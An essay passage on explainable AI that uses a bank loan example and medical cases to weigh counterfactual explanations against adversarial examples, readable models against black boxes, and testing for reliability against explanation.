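Suppose a bank's network gives each applicant a score and approves anyone who gets at least 38. One applicant gets 30. The application form asks about income, place of birth and, as in an example from Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, the number of pets. An expert runs the network again with altered forms and finds three changes that would each have been enough:

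| Change to the form | New score |
|---|---|
| £8,000 more income | 38 |
| Birthplace in a different region | 38 |
| Two more pets | 38 |

The customer can act on the first result by applying again after a pay rise. They would also want to know about the birthplace, because it gives them grounds to contest the refusal.

A regulator would care most about the birthplace, but couldn't judge the system from one refusal. The regulator needs to know how often a different birthplace would change the decision across thousands of applications, and whether the network also infers birthplace from other entries.

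The effect of pets is mainly a problem for the engineer. It suggests that the network has learned a chance correlation in the training data, and the engineer needs to find the past loans or internal features responsible. Finding them may require access to the weights and many hours of work, and the resulting explanation would mean little to the customer.

All three results are true, but a bank that mentioned only the income would mislead the customer about the decision. Langenbucher and Bauer saw this danger in letting companies choose their own examples.

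### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

Each row of the table is a counterfactual explanation, the kind that the Court of Justice suggested might be acceptable in CK's case. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions because they are easy to understand and do not require anyone to open the black box. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out an awkward fact about them. The search that produces them is the same as the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong. In both cases, a computer looks for the altered input x′ that solves

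minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ y

Here x is the original input, f is the network, y is its original output, y′ is the output someone wants instead, and d measures how far apart the two inputs are. The result may be the same loan application with a higher income, or the same photograph with faint specks that change its label from correct to wrong.

Which change the search selects depends on d. Suppose d divides each change by the typical difference between applicants, which is £10,000 for income and one for pets. The extra £8,000 then counts as 0.8 and the two pets as 2, so the search selects the extra income. Someone trying to fool the bank would count a change as small if the bank is unlikely to check it, and would choose the pets. Wachter and colleagues thought that a d that favours changing only a few entries would separate explanations from adversarial examples. But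 Browne and Swift cite research in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network mislabel an image. Such a change involves as few entries as possible, but it does not explain the label to anyone looking at the picture.

Browne and Swift conclude that an explanation is meaningful when it uses inputs that mean something to the listener, such as income, rather than the redness of one pixel.

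Freiesleben objects that the type of data cannot be what separates adversarial examples from counterfactuals, because people have built adversarial examples for tabular data and meaningful counterfactuals for images. An adversarial example has to make the model wrong, while a counterfactual only has to change its output. For example, if a classifier of handwritten digits is perfect, then for any image of a 3 there is some closest image that it labels 9. That image is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example because it really does show a 9.

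Freiesleben is right about what makes an input adversarial, but Browne and Swift are closer to what makes it explanatory. An input can be both, as the pets example shows. Two more pets don't make anyone more likely to repay, so approving the applicant because of them would be a mistake, but learning that the network would do so reveals something important about it. Browne and Swift make the same point about a hiring decision that depends on race or gender, where the counterfactual explains the decision even if it only justifies throwing it out. Even the single-pixel change can show an engineer that the network is fragile.

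*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) derives conditions under which popular methods for producing counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. So a bank can't assume that software sold for producing explanations will avoid changes like the one involving pets, and someone has to judge whether the result makes sense.

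For images and text, Browne and Swift hoped that counterfactuals could one day refer to what the hidden units represent, as in the hubcap example that Saba rejects. They thought researchers had not yet shown that such meanings could be found reliably. Researchers have since produced such a counterfactual by replacing the representation of Texas inside Haiku with that of California.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

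If an explanation is meaningful only when it helps a listener understand, it should be tested on listeners. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, looked for such tests in 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user interview" and found that 128 included tests of their explanations on people (their employer, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gives the number as 126). Either count is about 0.7 per cent of all the papers searched. The researchers had expected 30 or 40 per cent.

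The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of test, and the team could have missed many papers. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which included an evaluation with users. Even at that rate, most researchers who offered explanations did not test with users whether they helped.

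Many of the tests that researchers did run were weak. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable, or compared it with an alternative full of obvious errors. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Researchers often tested college students instead of the doctors or pilots who were supposed to use the system.

Automated checks are easier to run, but they can rate worse explanations as better. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) deliberately damaged some explanations and found that some widely used quality measures rated the damaged versions as better. Their own measure tests whether the model's outputs can be reconstructed from the explanation. This is close to testing whether a listener could predict the model, but it can't show whether a real listener would understand the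 explanation.

### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and instead use interpretable models, which are simple enough to follow directly. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted by Guillaud (2026) in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, sums up part of the argument by saying that if the explanations of a black box are always right, it isn't a black box, and if they are sometimes wrong, nobody can trust them.

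The dilemma leaves out explanations that are accurate for one decision but don't cover others. "With £8,000 more income, you would have been approved" is exactly true of the bank's network, even though the network is still a black box.

A better argument for Rudin's position is that the black box may be unnecessary. Borrowers default partly because of accidents nobody could foresee, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and many different models may do about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, and if the set is large, it may well include a simple model. *Falling Trees* (2026) points to proofs that competitive simpler models exist for noisy data in tables, the kind a bank has. The same variety makes after-the-fact explanations less useful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models with almost the same accuracy gave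 contradictory explanations, for example that an entry helped in one model and hurt in the other. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) cites research showing that explanations in credit scoring also become less stable as the imbalance between common and rare outcomes grows, which is a problem because defaults are usually rare.

A medical case reported in Nautilus shows that patients' lives can depend on whether people can understand a model. A team in Pittsburgh trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of complications and could be treated as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But another model, made of readable rules, contained a rule that would have sent patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients to intensive care, where they did so well that asthma looked protective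 in the data. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody would have seen it by reading their weights.

The accuracy lost by using a readable model varies from task to task. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) cite a recent comparison as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy. They also compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets, and found that none was consistently best at yes-or-no classification. A bank would therefore have to try several before concluding that readable models were less accurate.

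*XNNTab* (2025) compares three black boxes with three interpretable models on seven datasets, using macro F1, which gives equal weight to each category and is 1 for a perfect model. The best interpretable model scored between 0.001 above and 0.064 below the best black box. But on six of the seven datasets, that interpretable model was the paper's new method, a neural network whose hidden features people have to interpret with the help of a sparse autoencoder. The better of the two traditional models, logistic regression and a decision tree, scored between 0.015 and 0.19 below the best black box.

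*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents models that show how much weight each labelled example had in a prediction. On 55 datasets, they performed within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable black box. The weights are a partial explanation, so a loan applicant could see which past borrowers counted most, but a neural network calculates how similar the borrowers are, and how it does so remains hidden.

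A small loss of accuracy can also understate how much worse the decisions are. In a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), readable rules settled 93.5 per cent of cases. Overall accuracy was 1.4 percentage points below that of XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, but the average decision cost was 9.1 per cent higher. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2 per cent of kidneys that only one of the two readable models could certify. For a bank, this suggests using readable rules for clear cases and looking more closely at the rest.

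For lending, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which models that combine many predictors gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC measures how often a model ranks a borrower who repaid above one who defaulted, so this gain means putting three to five more of every 100 such pairs in the right order. As a compromise, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) proposes training a black box, finding the 10 or 20 inputs it relies on most, and building a readable model from those. Black boxes keep improving. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report rankings in which pretrained neural networks now compete at the top of a field that boosted trees dominated for decades. The rankings measure how often a method wins rather than by how much, so they don't show what a bank would lose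 by choosing a simpler model.

Even a mathematically sophisticated company may accept lower accuracy in exchange for a clearer model. According to Nautilus, the IBM researcher Dmitry Malioutov offered a large insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate model made of rules. The company chose the rules because its staff could relate to them better, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. The choice was not necessarily wise, since people can also feel comfortable with a rule that is wrong.

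Rudin's advice is most convincing for decisions based on a few dozen named inputs. It is much less useful for scans, speech or open-ended text, where the inputs are pixels or tokens and a short list of rules rarely works well. If a readable model detected fewer cancers, choosing it for its clarity would harm patients.

### Testing as a substitute for explanation

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used examples from medicine to argue that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They rely on these drugs because trials showed that the drugs help. Doctors have also adopted treatments that had persuasive explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, a hospital may harm its patients if it rejects a more accurate model because nobody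 can explain it.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had given a more general account in their 2018 work on computer simulations. They accept Humphreys' point that some computations are essentially opaque to people, but argue that people can still be justified in trusting the results if the process is reliable. People can gather evidence of reliability by checking the program and comparing its results with measurements, testing whether the results hold when the assumptions change, reviewing the method's record of successes and failures, and drawing on expert judgment.

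But a test covers only the conditions in which it was run. The Pittsburgh networks did best on the hospital's records, but would have been dangerous if the hospital had used them to decide who went home. Nautilus describes a clearer case from 1996, when Adrian Thompson had software design an electronic circuit to tell two tones apart. The circuit worked almost perfectly, but it relied on faint electrical interference between its components, and it failed when Thompson copied it to other components or changed the temperature.

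The doctors who read the rule found the asthma problem without putting anyone at risk. London could answer that medicine requires trials under realistic conditions as well as good results on old records, and a proper trial would probably have exposed the problem too. But it would have done so by sending people with asthma home. Reliability figures also can't show whether a particular decision is right. Even if a bank shows that its network is right about 95 per cent of applicants, a refused customer can't tell whether they are among the other 5 per cent.

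### Whether interpretability is the right demand

Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the debate over interpretability focuses on the wrong problem. In her view, "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. She argued that they should pursue those aims directly. For example, an auditor can check whether a bank discriminates by comparing its decisions and mistakes across groups of applicants, or by examining the data used to train its algorithm. Krishnan argued that treating interpretability as the problem rules out such solutions prematurely.

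The complaint about meaning has some support. Nautilus reports that the panellists at a workshop on interpretability each defined the term differently. They seemed to agree that an interpretable model has to be simple, but they disagreed about what "simple" meant.

However, direct tests work best for harms that people have already thought of. An auditor who compares applicants by birthplace will not discover that the network favors applicants with pets, and the Pittsburgh team wasn't looking for a rule about asthma. A customer who wants to contest a refusal also needs to know the reason for it, because it is hard to challenge a decision without knowing what it was based on. Krishnan's argument is therefore stronger against requiring interpretability everywhere than against seeking explanations at all.

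### The standard for human decisions

John Zerilli and three co-authors argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than people, whose decisions are opaque too. For example, shoppers studied by Nisbett and Wilson confidently gave the wrong reasons for choosing a pair of stockings. When people justify their actions to one another, such as refusing a loan, they refer to beliefs, aims and reasons, not to neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of algorithms should be at a similar level, and that asking for the inner workings can set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful.

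This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an explanation must cover every weight, but people's reasons can be useful even when their self-knowledge is imperfect. A manager can ask a loan officer why he refused an applicant and, if he cites low income, object when he then approves someone with the same income and a worse record. A language model can also give reasons when asked, but its next decision may not be consistent with them. A flaw in a network can also affect every applicant at once, while one officer's prejudice affects the people that officer sees. If human explanations are poor, that may be a reason to ask people for better ones rather than accept poor ones from machines.

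### Facts that would settle part of the dispute

For any particular use, much of this disagreement is about things that someone could measure. A bank can train a readable model on the same loans as its network and compare their mistakes. If the readable model does as well, London has no reason to prefer the network, and the bank loses almost nothing by following Rudin's advice. If it does much worse, the bank has to say who will bear the cost of the extra mistakes.

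It also matters whether future applicants will resemble those in the tests. Reliability is a better substitute for explanation in a stable setting, where mistakes are discovered quickly, than in one where the decisions change the data. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't tell which refusals were mistakes.

Krishnan's approach depends on whether people can list the possible harms in advance. The comparison with human decisions depends on whether the reasons a system gives predict its later decisions as well as a loan officer's reasons predict the officer's. Researchers could test this by giving both the same series of applications.

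Even if all these measurements favoured the network, some people would still hold that a bank owes a refused customer a reason. This is a disagreement about how institutions should treat people, which accuracy figures cannot settle.
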